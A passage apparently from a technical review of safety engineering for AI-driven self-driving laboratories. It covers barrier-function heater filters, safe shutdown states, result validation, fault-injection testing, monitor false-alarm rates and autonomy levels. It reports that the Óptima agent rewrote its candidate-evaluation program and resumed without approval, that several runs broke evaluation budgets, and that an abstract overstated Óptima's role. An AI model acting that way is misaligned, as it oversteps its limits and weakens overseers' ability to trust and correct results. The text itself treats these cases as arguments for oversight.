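- The simulator does not reproduce every feature of each device, so the real hardware may do something different.
- A separate tool for scanning files can run a program before the filter has reviewed it.

The first gap exists because the check blocks only known bad constructs. Wang and colleagues propose accepting only constructs on an approved list instead. Every successful evasion used at least one indirect form of code that appeared in none of the calibration programs, so such a list should stop these evasions with little disruption to normal work.

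The preprint also gives conflicting accounts of what happens to a device with no set limits. According to the design description, the filter blocks the program and calls a person, but in the table of test results, an undeclared channel is out of scope and passes. A laboratory should test this case itself before relying on the software.

Approvals can also go out of date. Once a program has passed, the filter stores the approval and skips the simulation next time. If an operator then lowers a limit from 10 volts to 8, the program can still apply 10 volts until the operator cancels its approval by hand.

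The filter was designed to catch honest mistakes, and its results against them are strong for a first test on real control hardware. But the filter is software, and it checks a program before the program runs. If an amplifier sticks on afterwards, only a physical interlock can turn it off.

### Deriving a filter for a heater

A filter can also correct a command while an experiment is running. It can use a control barrier function, which measures how far a system is from its safety limit. *Safe-SDL* proposes running such filters on dedicated hardware below the laboratory's other software.

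Take a vessel that must stay below 80 °C. The safety margin is

h = 80 − T,

where T is the temperature.

The next step is a model of how the temperature changes. The heater at full power warms the vessel by 10 °C per minute, and u is the fraction of full power, from 0 to 1. The room is at 25 °C, and the vessel loses heat to it at a rate of 0.02 per minute for each degree of difference. Together, these give

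rate of temperature rise = 10u − 0.02 × (T − 25).

A rule that merely required h to be positive would allow full power at 79.9 °C. The barrier condition instead limits how fast the margin can shrink, and tightens that limit as the margin gets smaller:

rate of change of h ≥ −0.2 × h.

With the constant set at 0.2 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth of its current size per minute. Even at the fastest permitted rate, the margin follows h(0) × e^(−0.2t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A vessel that starts below 80 °C therefore stays below it, provided the model is right and the heater can always meet the condition.

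Since h falls exactly as fast as T rises, the condition becomes

10u − 0.02 × (T − 25) ≤ 0.2 × (80 − T).

At 75 °C, the vessel loses 0.02 × 50 = 1 °C per minute to the room. The margin is 5 °C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 °C per minute. Therefore 10u − 1 ≤ 1, so u ≤ 0.2.

If the planner's settings lead the controller to request a power of 0.6, the filter replaces it with 0.2, the closest value that meets the condition. At 0.6, the vessel would have warmed by 5 °C per minute and reached the limit in about a minute. Other temperatures give these results:

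| Temperature | Fastest rise allowed | Loss to the room | Highest power allowed | A request for 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 6 °C per minute | 0.5 °C per minute | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 60 °C | 4 °C per minute | 0.7 °C per minute | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 70 °C | 2 °C per minute | 0.9 °C per minute | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 75 °C | 1 °C per minute | 1.0 °C per minute | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80 °C | 0 | 1.1 °C per minute | 0.11 | 0.11 |

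The filter starts to reduce the power at about 53 °C, well before any danger, so it slows some harmless heating. With a larger constant, it would intervene later. At a constant of 1 per minute, the request for 0.6 at 75 °C would pass unchanged, but a 20-second delay in the thermometer would then hide a rise of almost 2 °C.

The method also requires the heater to act directly on the quantity being limited. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such filters, notes that otherwise the basic condition does not depend on the control input. If the heater warms a thick metal block and the block warms the liquid, changing the heater's power does not immediately change how fast the liquid warms. The filter then needs a more complex condition that includes the block's temperature.

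### When no heater setting is safe

Now suppose a reaction in the vessel, which the model omits, adds 3 °C per minute. At 75 °C, the true rate of rise is 10u − 1 + 3. The condition allows a rate of at most 1, so u would have to be −0.1 or lower, but a heater cannot run at negative power. Even with the heater off, the vessel warms by 2 °C per minute, twice the permitted rate.

The filter, still using the old model, allows a power of 0.2 and reduces it as the vessel warms. The temperature passes 80 °C after about 1.4 minutes. Turning the heater off immediately would delay this only to about 2.6 minutes. If the reaction kept releasing heat at the same rate, heat loss to the room would not balance it until 175 °C, but many reactions would speed up well below that temperature.

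If the reaction added only 0.5 °C per minute, the filter could compensate by reducing the power, and the vessel would settle at 82.5 °C. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, the filter protects a larger region than the original safe one. In this example, the overshoot is the disturbance divided by the constant, 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 °C. A laboratory that expected disturbances of that size could set the filter's limit 2.5 °C lower, at 77.5 °C.

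Adding the reaction to the model would not remove the difficulty either. With the reaction's 3 °C per minute included, turning the heater off satisfies the condition only below about 69 °C. A vessel at 65 °C passes the check but keeps warming, and a few minutes later no setting is acceptable. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this conflict between a safety condition and what the equipment can physically do. For simple classes of system, they show how to calculate in advance where the filter will have a solution and whether it will continue to have one.

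With the heater off, the vessel must be cooled by at least 1 °C per minute to meet the condition at 75 °C. Holding it at 80 °C takes 1.9 °C per minute of cooling, because the reaction adds 3 °C per minute and the room removes only 1.1 °C. The software should also have a fixed response for when it finds no solution, such as turning off the heater, starting full cooling and closing the reagent feed.

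The mistake in the model is detectable before then. At a power of 0.2, the model predicts a rise of 1 °C per minute, but the thermometer shows 4. A separate trip on the rate of rise could react within seconds and would need no model of the reaction.

### When stopping is the dangerous action

Switching off the power is a safe response for most single instruments, but some equipment needs power to remain safe. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep running. Active protection is harder to make reliable because the electricity and water it uses become part of the safety system.

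Stopping a device can waste work or create a hazard. In the trapped-ion experiments, turning off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions loses all of them, and the researchers have to reload the trap, so Wang and colleagues reserve that action for a person. A robot that loses compressed air may open its gripper and drop a flask of solvent. A spring that holds the gripper closed prevents this.

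For a stirred reaction that produces heat, a complete shutdown can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. The reagent already in the vessel keeps reacting, and without stirring, its heat escapes more slowly through the walls. HSE gives the example of a stirrer that loses its blades, which may lead to a runaway reaction. A shaft-speed sensor would not detect this because the bare shaft still turns, so HSE recommends measuring the torque.

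The earlier dosing calculation shows how much time an interlock has to act. The reactor starts at 40 °C, warms by 1 °C for each kilojoule released, and receives enough reagent over 30 minutes to release 50 kJ. If the stirrer fails and the feed continues, enough unreacted reagent collects in 24 minutes to release 40 kJ, which would heat the vessel to its 80 °C limit if it all reacted at once. If an interlock closes the feed within a minute of the stirrer failing, the collected reagent would warm the vessel by less than 2 °C.

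The safe state for this reaction is therefore a combination of things that stop and things that keep going:

| Part | Safe state | How it gets there if the power fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reagent feed** | Closed | A spring shuts the valve |
| **Heater** | Off | The contactor opens |
| **Stirrer** | Running | A battery takes over |
| **Cooling** | Running at full capacity | A battery drives the pump, or a spring opens a valve to a raised water tank |
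| **Pressure relief** | Free to open | It needs no power |

The vessel has to stay in this state until the unreacted reagent is gone, so the battery must last at least that long. If the stirrer has stopped, it should not restart automatically when power returns, because restarting could mix all the accumulated reagent at once. A chemist has to decide how to proceed.

ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to keep power on long enough to bring a machine to rest in a controlled way, and it allows separate buttons to cover separate parts of an installation. One button can therefore stop the robot arm and close the reagent feed while stirring and cooling continue. But someone whose sleeve is caught in the stirrer needs it to stop immediately. A fixed guard over the stirrer shaft avoids this conflict because nobody can reach the part that has to keep turning.

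A smaller batch removes much of the problem. *Safe-SDL* recommends designs that would let the equipment survive a complete loss of cooling. If the reactor held only enough reagent to release 30 kJ, its contents would reach at most 70 °C even if everything reacted at once with the power off.

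## Checking results before the next experiment

An interlock can keep a reactor cool throughout a campaign even if all the campaign's conclusions are wrong. If the detector misses the product in a vial and the software records a yield of zero, the planner stops trying similar conditions. The experiments it chooses instead are safe and within budget, but they are based on the incorrect yield.

The gates don't catch a bad measurement, so something has to check each result before the planner uses it. The Toronto planner flagged its two failed wells itself, but a numerical optimiser can't do this and treats every number as information about the chemistry, whatever caused it. Sahinidis (2026), in *Data-driven Optimization*, notes that autonomous laboratories now rely almost exclusively on Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments.

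### A language model in charge of an optimiser

*La Agente Óptima* describes a system, Óptima, in which a language model sets up and supervises an optimiser but normally lets it choose the experiments. A coordinating agent discusses the goal with the researcher and interprets the results. A specialist agent writes a Python program that runs the experiments in a loop, and a separate service stores the results and does the Bayesian optimisation. The coordinating agent steps in only when something needs interpretation or a change of plan.

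The developers cite two studies as reasons not to let a language model choose everything. When Gupta and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the measured outcomes, their agents performed about as well as before, so the agents had evidently been relying on their training rather than the results. In a catalyst search by Cooper and colleagues (2026), a language model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection revealed. A team of experts, also limited to 160 experiments, found a more active catalyst.

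Óptima can change nearly everything about a campaign except how the optimiser calculates. When an operator asked for "greener" conditions and a high yield, Óptima wrote its own formula for greenness, with penalties for catalyst, reagents and light. In other campaigns it redefined the search space, or recommended stopping because further experiments were adding little.

The checks on these changes varied. In a campaign on a real liquid-mixing platform, an operator approved each small batch of experiments and each change to the search space. On a flow-chemistry platform, software rejected settings that the equipment did not support, and a technician had to confirm the layout of the vials before any chemistry began. The rules were looser in a purely computational search for laser materials. After a configuration error disrupted the run, Óptima rewrote the program that evaluates candidates, tested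 it and resumed without asking anyone.

That repair put nothing physical at risk. In a laboratory, the same freedom would let a planner change how yields are calculated from raw data, and one mistake would distort every later result. A person should therefore approve changes to the evaluation code, as with changes to the campaign limits. Óptima's optimisation service logs its actions, but by default an action remains in effect even if the service fails to log it.

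The developers also compared this design with three simpler ones, giving each 60 evaluations in three runs on each of two test problems. On a six-variable mathematical function, this design reached an average of 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for the design in which the model called the optimiser one step at a time. On a table of 1,728 real reactions, both designs found conditions with yields of at least 90% in every run.

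When eight different models took the specialist's role, 8 of 48 runs broke the test's rules. Seven of those runs did not keep to the required 60 evaluations, which is another reason to enforce budgets outside the planner's own programs.

### A failed reading recorded as 180°

The mixing platform shows how a wrong value spreads. The aim was to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. The specialist agent's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the angle of a droplet that does not wet the surface at all.

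One failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the platform could not make from its stock solutions. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Two more failures were mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. The platform had made those mixtures but returned no angle, and the false 180° readings steered the optimiser away from a promising region.

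An experimentalist traced the missing readings to a backlight that had shifted slightly, which prevented the image software from following the droplet's outline. Óptima did not have this information during the campaign, but when it reviewed the results, it correctly treated failed measurements as missing data rather than bad outcomes. It proposed a new campaign that would start from the 18 valid results and retry each failed measurement up to twice before leaving it out.

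The operator agreed, and the next five experiments ran without a failure. The best angle fell from 71.4° at the start to 68.1°, and then to 67.8° in a final experiment, still outside the target. A person found the physical fault, and Óptima corrected a mistake in a program that its own specialist had written, though the paper's abstract credits Óptima with identifying and correcting a measurement failure.

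A suspicious result can also be correct. The first experiment on the flow-chemistry platform gave a yield of exactly zero, and the analysis software marked the measurement as passing. The zero could mean that no product had formed or that the software had missed the product's signal. At the operator's request, Óptima examined the raw data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies compounds by how their atoms respond in a magnetic field. It confirmed that the instrument had run the intended scans and found no real peak where the product should appear, so the yield was in fact zero.

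Óptima's campaign raised the best yield from 30.0% to 58.8% in 23 valid experiments. A human-directed campaign on the same reaction reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, and had reached 63.9% by the time it had spent as much on consumables as Óptima's. Óptima's campaign used less than half the starting material and cost 13% less overall, even including the language model charges. With only one campaign of each kind, the comparison can't show which approach usually does better.

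### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over a self-driving laboratory's results concerns *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), a paper about the A-Lab that was later corrected. In it, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Models trained on published recipes generated the first recipes for each compound, and an algorithm based on thermodynamics generated new ones when those failed. The planner was not a modern language-model agent. Other software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, using the pattern a crystal makes when it scatters X-rays.

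In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. They judged the automated fitting of the diffraction patterns unreliable. They also objected that the predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed position in the crystal, whereas in many real materials two elements share positions at random. Ordered and disordered versions of a crystal can give very similar patterns, and many of the disordered versions were already known.

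In reply, the A-Lab team accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

A mistaken identification also affects which experiments the laboratory runs next. If the software wrongly reports that a recipe has made its target, the laboratory moves on to the next compound and never tries a better recipe.

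### The checks, from cheapest to most demanding

Blanks and controls belong in every batch. A blank contains everything except the ingredient under test, so a product signal in the blank points to contamination. A positive control has a known result. Christensen, Yunker and colleagues (2021), in *Automation isn't automatic*, note that ordinary magnetic stirring works less well near the edges of a rectangular plate. If the controls are only in the middle, they won't show this problem, and the planner might attribute low yields at the edge to the chemistry. Repeating a control through the night also reveals sensor drift.

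A control has to test the most likely alternative explanation. Ventura (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, gives the example of short proteins that kill cancer cells by damaging cell membranes in general. Without a matching test on normal cells, a model may report that the effect is specific to cancer.

The next check is the instrument's **quality flags**. The record should keep a measurement's status separate from its value, so that "no reading", "impossible to make" and "no product found" are not all recorded as the same number. However, according to a column on automated spectral analysis in Spectroscopy Europe, a pass may not mean a valid result, and a failed test does not always call for a manual review. Óptima's flow-chemistry program would also have halted after five zero yields or missing peaks in a row.

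Replicates show how much a result varies by chance. They need to be separate preparations, because injecting the same vial twice repeats any pipetting error. Even separate preparations share some faults, such as a mislabelled stock bottle.

A second measurement method can reveal an error that recurs identically every time an experiment is repeated. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced both its target and an unexpected ring-shaped by-product with the same mass. Mass spectrometry did not tell them apart at first, and the system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR, which responds to how the atoms are connected.

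*Safe-SDL* cites Christensen and colleagues and a 2025 review by Leong and colleagues, *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, for this case, but names no compound, laboratory or date. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. However, compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements are common, and they have the same mass, so replicates checked by mass alone would not have exposed the by-product, however many were run.

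**Independent reanalysis by fixed code** should start from the raw data, not the planner's summary. Critics have faulted the A-Lab's automated fitting, so a laboratory should first test such code on samples of known composition.

**Expert review** takes the most time, so it should go to surprising results and to claims that something is new. Software can pick out many of the surprising results. Óptima's optimisation service can store its prediction for each experiment and the prediction's uncertainty. A laboratory could send a chemist any result that differs from the prediction by more than three times that uncertainty, whether it looks too bad or too good. For a new compound, the expert should ask for a comparison with a reference sample where one exists. The Analytical Scientist reports that researchers studying the small molecules in living things often skip this step, and that their misidentifications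 can carry over into later studies and databases.

The first two checks are quick enough to run on every measurement. The others can wait until the planner is about to abandon a line of work, change direction or announce a result.

### When 55% is no better than 52%

Suppose the planner tests two solvents. One gives an average yield of 52% and the other 55%, and earlier repeats show that single results vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If each average comes from *n* separate preparations, the standard error of the difference is

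SE = 4 × √(2 / n).

With duplicates, n = 2 and the standard error is 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3 ± 1.96 × 4, or about −5 to +11 points. Even if the two solvents were identical, duplicates would show a gap of at least 3 points about 45% of the time.

To find how many replicates would be enough, the laboratory chooses two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula

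n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 3² ≈ 28.

The laboratory would need about 28 preparations with each solvent, or 56 in all. The table shows what smaller numbers would achieve if the true difference is 3 points:

| Replicates of each solvent | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the difference | Chance that the worse solvent looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 points | 12% | 23% |
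| 5 | 2.5 points | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 39% | 5% |
| 28 | 1.1 points | 80% | 0.3% |

At one result an hour, roughly the pace of Óptima's flow-chemistry campaign, 56 experiments would take more than two days. Few laboratories would spend that long to detect a 3-point difference in yield. Detecting a 10-point difference would take only about three replicates of each condition.

A planner that searches many conditions and reports the highest measured yield will tend to overstate it. Suppose 20 conditions all have a true yield of 52%, and the laboratory measures each once, with normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest measurement would be about 59.5% on average. The laboratory should repeat the apparent winner alongside its closest rival and compare them using only the new results.

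The planner also shouldn't keep adding replicates until a difference looks convincing. If it tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, it will report a difference about 14% of the time when none exists.

Fixed code should calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference between conditions, using new, separately prepared replicates whose number was set in advance. The planner may name a condition the winner only if the whole interval favours it. Otherwise, the planner must report a tie and give the interval. The report should list every excluded measurement and the reason for excluding it, so that the planner can't improve its case by discarding low yields.

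Laboratory services can enforce the rule by rejecting any "best condition" entry that lacks that calculation. For the two solvents, the planner would have to report a tie, and the chemist could choose the cheaper or less toxic one.

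## Testing the supervision and widening autonomy

If a rule that rejects unsupported "best condition" entries never rejects anything during a campaign, the planner may be behaving well or the rule may not work. The Toronto campaign did not establish which explanation applied to its approved-method list, its budget or its emergency stop.

Engineers settle such questions by fault injection, deliberately introducing a fault to see whether the safeguard responds. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, 2025) describes it as a well-known way to verify safety mechanisms in car software under the industry's safety standard, ISO 26262. The tester has to choose the fault's type, location and time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also specifies each fault's duration, severity and expected hazard. For vial 7, a tester might write: "The temperature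 reading freezes at 58 °C for ten minutes, so the heater should overheat the vial." If the tester didn't state the expected hazard, a test in which the fault never took effect would look like a pass.

The driving framework injects faults into high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint or cross a restricted area, instead of into sensors. A laboratory can do the same by replacing the planner with a short script that sends bad requests, such as a procedure with a missing cooling step or a request for a 21st injection when the budget allows 20. This tests the gates without waiting for the language model to make the mistake.

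### From recordings to real campaigns

Replaying recorded data is the cheapest test. The laboratory feeds old sensor readings and requests to its gates and monitors, with no equipment connected. Replaying campaigns that went well shows how often a monitor would have stopped safe work. Testers can also alter copies of the recordings, for example by repeating a message. But replay cannot test recovery, because the recorded data doesn't change in response to the monitor's actions. For example, if the monitor turns off the heater, the recorded temperature keeps rising.

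A simulated instrument reacts to commands, and testers can overheat it or crash its robot arm without damaging real equipment. In a variation called hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real controllers to a simulated environment. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test system of this kind for driving, which delays sensor data by controlled amounts and treats data that arrives too late as lost. A laboratory could delay its thermometer readings by 1, 5 and 30 seconds to see at which delay the monitor stops relying on them.

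The next tests use real equipment with harmless materials, such as water and food dye. Colour matching suits this stage because a wrong or repeated transfer can change the colour. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) studied it as a benchmark task. Tests with water can reveal errors in timing, volume and order, but not whether the supervision would cope with a reaction that produces heat.

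Real campaigns come last, with small quantities and someone in the room. At this stage, testers should introduce only faults that cannot hurt anyone, such as a lost message about a finished measurement.

### Sixteen bugs in a Vancouver laboratory

Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues followed a similar sequence at the University of British Columbia, described in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024). RABIT is conventional software that intercepts each command from an experiment script. It checks the command's preconditions, such as whether a device's door is open before the robot arm reaches in. After the command runs, it compares the state the devices report with the expected state.

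The team tested RABIT in a simulator, then on a testbed, and finally on the laboratory's real equipment. The testbed had two inexpensive robot arms and cardboard or toy copies of the other devices. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed* describes one of the testbed's workflows, in which an arm carries a vial through dosing, shaking and heating.

RABIT detected every deliberate violation of its own rules, which showed that the rules worked as written. In a harder test, a colleague changed the scripts as an inexperienced programmer might, by deleting commands, reordering them or entering wrong coordinates. RABIT detected eight of the 16 potentially unsafe changes. After the team modified RABIT, it detected 12, and the simulator caught one more, for a combined rate of 81%.

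The team made those changes after seeing what RABIT had missed, then tested it again on the same bugs. The 81% therefore shows that the repairs worked. The original 50% is a better guide to how RABIT would handle unfamiliar bugs, though with only 16 bugs, the true rate could be from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the rate to expect in real use. A laboratory should reserve some faults for the final test and keep them secret from the engineers who build its safeguards.

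The missed bugs also show why testing cannot end with a simulator. On the testbed, an arm broke a vial by lowering it into the platform, because RABIT had accounted for the size of the arm but not for the vial in its gripper. In another case, the arm never picked up its vial, and the experiment continued without it. RABIT could not detect this because the gripper had no pressure sensor.

RABIT halts the experiment when it raises an alert. Wattoo and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous if the robot arm is holding a volatile substance, since someone may bump into it. To pass a fault test, the equipment has to reach a safe state, which may require more than stopping.

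### Five faults and what counts as a pass

The tests below use water and dye, and the thermal cut-out stays active throughout.

| Fault | How to introduce it | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| **Stale sensor** | Freeze the reading for vial 7 at 58 °C while the heater is on | The monitor notices the old timestamp within its time limit and turns off the heater, which stays off until a person has checked the thermometer |
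| **Lost message** | Discard the robot's reply after it has added dye to the vial | Laboratory services check the robot's own record before sending anything again, and the vial's weight shows a single dose |
| **Duplicate command** | Send a transfer request twice with the same identifier, then again with a new one | The robot makes one transfer, and the software holds the request with the new identifier because the plan contains no second transfer |
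| **Wrong inventory** | Swap the bottles of red and blue dye without updating the database | A barcode scan stops the transfer before the robot draws any liquid |
| **Unreachable reviewer** | Trigger a request for approval at night, having asked the reviewer not to answer | The request stays pending, the backup reviewer gets a call on time, and the equipment remains safe until someone responds |

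Each fault has a version that is harder to detect. A broken thermometer may keep sending 58 °C with new timestamps, which would pass a check for old data. Catching this takes a separate sensor, or a rule that the temperature has to change when the heater is at high power. If someone swaps the bottles' labels as well as their positions, the barcodes will look right, and only measuring the liquid will reveal the mistake.

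Faults can also coincide. The frozen thermometer is a harder test if the reviewer is unreachable at the same time. Restarting the server partway through is useful too, because it may erase a count of earlier faults or release a request that was on hold.

As when testing a plan checker, the tester should mix these trials with ordinary runs that contain no fault.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a laboratory needs to know:

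- **Missed hazards:** the share of unsafe actions that went ahead. Fault injection makes this measurable, because the tester knows how many unsafe actions there were.
- **False interventions:** the share of safe actions that the supervision blocked, stopped or changed.
- **Delay from hazard to action:** the time from the start of the fault until the equipment is in a safe state.
- **Recovery:** the share of interrupted runs that resumed correctly or ended safely, and how long this took.
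- **Human interventions per run:** every time a person had to step in, including to free a jammed rack or restart a program.

The measured delay can vary considerably with the definition used. Suppose a thermometer cable comes loose, the monitor detects the fault after 30 seconds, it sends the command to turn off the heater a second later, and the power goes off two seconds after that. *Safe-SDL* measures from detection to the start of the protective action, which gives one second. Zhang and colleagues measure from the failure to the safe state, which gives at least 33 seconds. The longer figure is the one to compare with the time a vial can take to overheat.

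### The L3-Bench protocol

The most detailed test plan for this purpose is L3-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues set out in October 2026. Its three kinds of task are making a series of dilutions, adjusting a titration in response to measurements, and recovering from faults such as a slipped grip, a displaced container or a communication timeout.

The protocol specifies four test conditions: normal operation, injected faults, altered measurements (for example, with added noise or delay), and the replacement of a device with another that does the same job. Testers score complete episodes, from the submission of a task until it finishes or stops safely, so a successful grasp earns no credit if the experiment later fails. They must set the thresholds before seeing any results.

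L3-Bench also compares runs with and without the safety gate to measure how much the gate slows normal work. Zhang and colleagues restrict runs without the gate to simulation or to hardware-in-the-loop tests that have passed a risk assessment, and they keep physical interlocks active in the hardware tests.

One of the main scores is the cost of an episode in time,

C = t + η₁ × n_retry + η₂ × n_human,

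where t is the elapsed time, n_retry the number of times a device had to try again, and n_human the number of human interventions. The weights η₁ and η₂ convert retries and interventions into time.

Suppose one system takes 10 hours with one intervention, and another takes 9 hours with five, both without retries. If each intervention counts as half an hour, the totals are 10.5 and 11.5 hours, and the slower system scores better. If each counts as six minutes, the totals are 10.1 and 9.5 hours, and the faster system scores better. The protocol requires testers to fix the weights in advance because a team that set them afterwards could choose which system scored better.

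L3-Bench describes how a laboratory can run the tests. Zhang and colleagues list the full results as pending, so they give no scores from other systems for comparison.

### Fifty false stops for nine real ones

A monitor can perform well on each measure separately and still be wrong most of the times it acts. Suppose a planner requests 1,000 actions, 10 of which are unsafe. The monitor catches 90% of the unsafe actions and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. It then makes

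0.90 × 10 = 9 justified stops and 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 false ones.

Only 9 of about 59 stops, or 15%, are justified, and one unsafe action still gets through. The assumed false intervention rate of 5% is lower than the 6.2% that the best version of LabGuard had in simulation.

The share of justified stops depends heavily on how rare the hazards are:

| Unsafe actions per 1,000 | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions stopped | Justified stops | False stops | Share of stops justified |
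|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 62% |

An unchanged monitor seems to get worse as the planner improves. If the planner makes a tenth as many unsafe requests, the share of the monitor's stops that are justified falls from 15% to 2%. Tests can hide this because they usually contain many hazards. On a set that is 70% unsafe, like the one Yang and colleagues replayed to LabGuard, about 98% of the same monitor's stops would be justified.

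If an operator needs five minutes to investigate each stop, the 50 false stops take more than four hours. Operators will probably learn to press "resume" without looking. If they do this for 30% of the justified stops, the monitor and operator together prevent only 63% of unsafe actions. A monitor that caught 80% of unsafe actions but rarely raised a false alarm would do better, if operators investigated every stop.

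Wattoo and colleagues visited the Berlinguette Lab, also at the University of British Columbia, where staff had stopped using safety sensors because the sensors might frequently malfunction or raise false alarms. This is one laboratory's experience, but it shows that staff may abandon a sensitive monitor and lose its protection altogether.

The number of false stops a laboratory should tolerate depends on the harm that a justified stop would prevent. Fifty false stops may be acceptable if the ninth justified stop prevents a release of toxic gas, but not if it only saves a plate of dye. When the evidence is weak, a laboratory can also respond more mildly by holding one request for a second check while the rest of the campaign continues.

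### Safe-SDL's levels of autonomy

Test results should help to decide how much the planner may do alone. *Safe-SDL* proposes six levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| **0: Manual** | Gives advice | Keep full control |
| **1: Assisted** | Proposes and carries out steps | Approve every step |
| **2: Human-on-the-loop** | Runs experiments | Watch continuously |
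| **3: Bounded autonomy** | Runs by itself within a strict operational design domain | Stand by |
| **4: Supervised autonomy** | Runs by itself for extended periods | Check periodically |
| **5: Full autonomy** | Runs independently | Nothing; *Safe-SDL* considers this level out of reach at present |

The name L3-Bench refers to a different scale, on which level 3 means that a system adapts an experiment to its measurements.

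Like the type of approval, the level can differ between parts of a campaign.

*Safe-SDL* bases promotion on performance instead of a timetable. A system moves from level 2 to level 3 only after an incident-free record of "typically hundreds of successful operations". After a safety incident or a broken constraint, it automatically drops to a lower level. It can advance again only after people have found the cause and verified the correction.

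*La Agente Óptima* describes a less demanding rule, which resets its count of repeated faults to zero when a person takes responsibility for the equipment or a run finishes successfully. One good run is reasonable evidence that a jam has cleared, but it is very little evidence that a planner should have more freedom.

The word "operations" in the promotion rule needs a definition. A laboratory should count complete runs rather than hardware operations, because at AutoDNA's pace a system would complete 300 hardware operations in less than six hours.

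### What 300 clean runs prove

Even 300 complete runs without an incident are weaker evidence than they sound. If each run has a probability p of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

| Clean runs | Incident rate that the record can rule out | Time needed at 20 runs a day |
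|---|---|---|
| 50 | Above about 6% | 2.5 days |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 15 days |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% | 50 days |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 150 days |

At 20 runs a day, a rate of 1% means an incident every five days on average. That might be tolerable for spilled dye but not for burst vials of solvent. "Hundreds" of runs can therefore support promotion for work where an incident would do little damage. To show a rate below 0.1%, the laboratory needs about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one incident occurs.

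The same formula applies to fault tests, so a safeguard that passes all ten trials could still fail about a quarter of the time.

Restarting the count of clean runs after every incident can also let a system qualify for promotion without improving. A system with a constant incident rate of 1% would, on average, complete its first streak of 300 clean runs after about 1,900 runs and 19 incidents. The laboratory should keep earlier incidents in the calculation unless it can show that a correction removed their cause.

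The calculation also assumes that the laboratory notices every incident. If it detects only half, 300 apparently clean runs rule out only rates above about 2%. A missed-hazard rate from fault injection helps show how much to trust a clean record.

### When the record no longer applies

The 300 runs cover one combination of planner, prompt, materials, equipment and supervision. Changing any of these can introduce failures that could not have appeared in the earlier runs.

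A new model version may send different requests in the same situation, even if it scores better on general tests. The previous version's record is therefore weak evidence of how often the new one will make mistakes, and 50 runs without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 6%. At 20 runs a day, a record of 3,000 runs takes five months, so a laboratory may replace its model before completing one.

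A new reagent can release more heat, react with something already in the vial or block a sensor's view, so three hundred runs with aqueous buffers provide no evidence of how safely a system would handle diethyl ether.

A new instrument may report its failures differently. Wattoo and colleagues found that one of their testbed arms silently skipped a command to move to an impossible position, while the other halted with an error. A script that had run safely on the second arm could cause a collision on the first, because the first arm might skip a detour around an obstacle and go straight to the next position.

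Some test results remain valid when the laboratory changes its language model. For example, a thermal cut-out does not depend on the model, so its tests still apply. After a change, the laboratory can list which safeguards are affected, repeat their fault tests and run the first campaigns at a lower level of autonomy. It should also keep the same model version throughout each campaign, so that a supplier's update cannot change the planner partway through.

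### A log that can explain an incident

People have to reconstruct an incident to decide whether it should count against the planner, a monitor or a device. Zhang and colleagues propose a log with six kinds of event: a proposal, a gate's decision, a command being sent, the device's acknowledgement, completion, and any action to compensate for a failure. Every event has its own identifier and lists the events that led to it.

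The table shows how such a log would separate three incidents in which vial 7 did not reach the intended 60 °C:

| Log entry | Bad proposal | Blocked action | Device fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | 60 °C | 60 °C | 60 °C |
| Planner's request | 80 °C | 60 °C | 60 °C |
| Gate's decision | Allowed | Refused because the thermometer reading was old | Allowed |
| Command sent | 80 °C | None | 60 °C |
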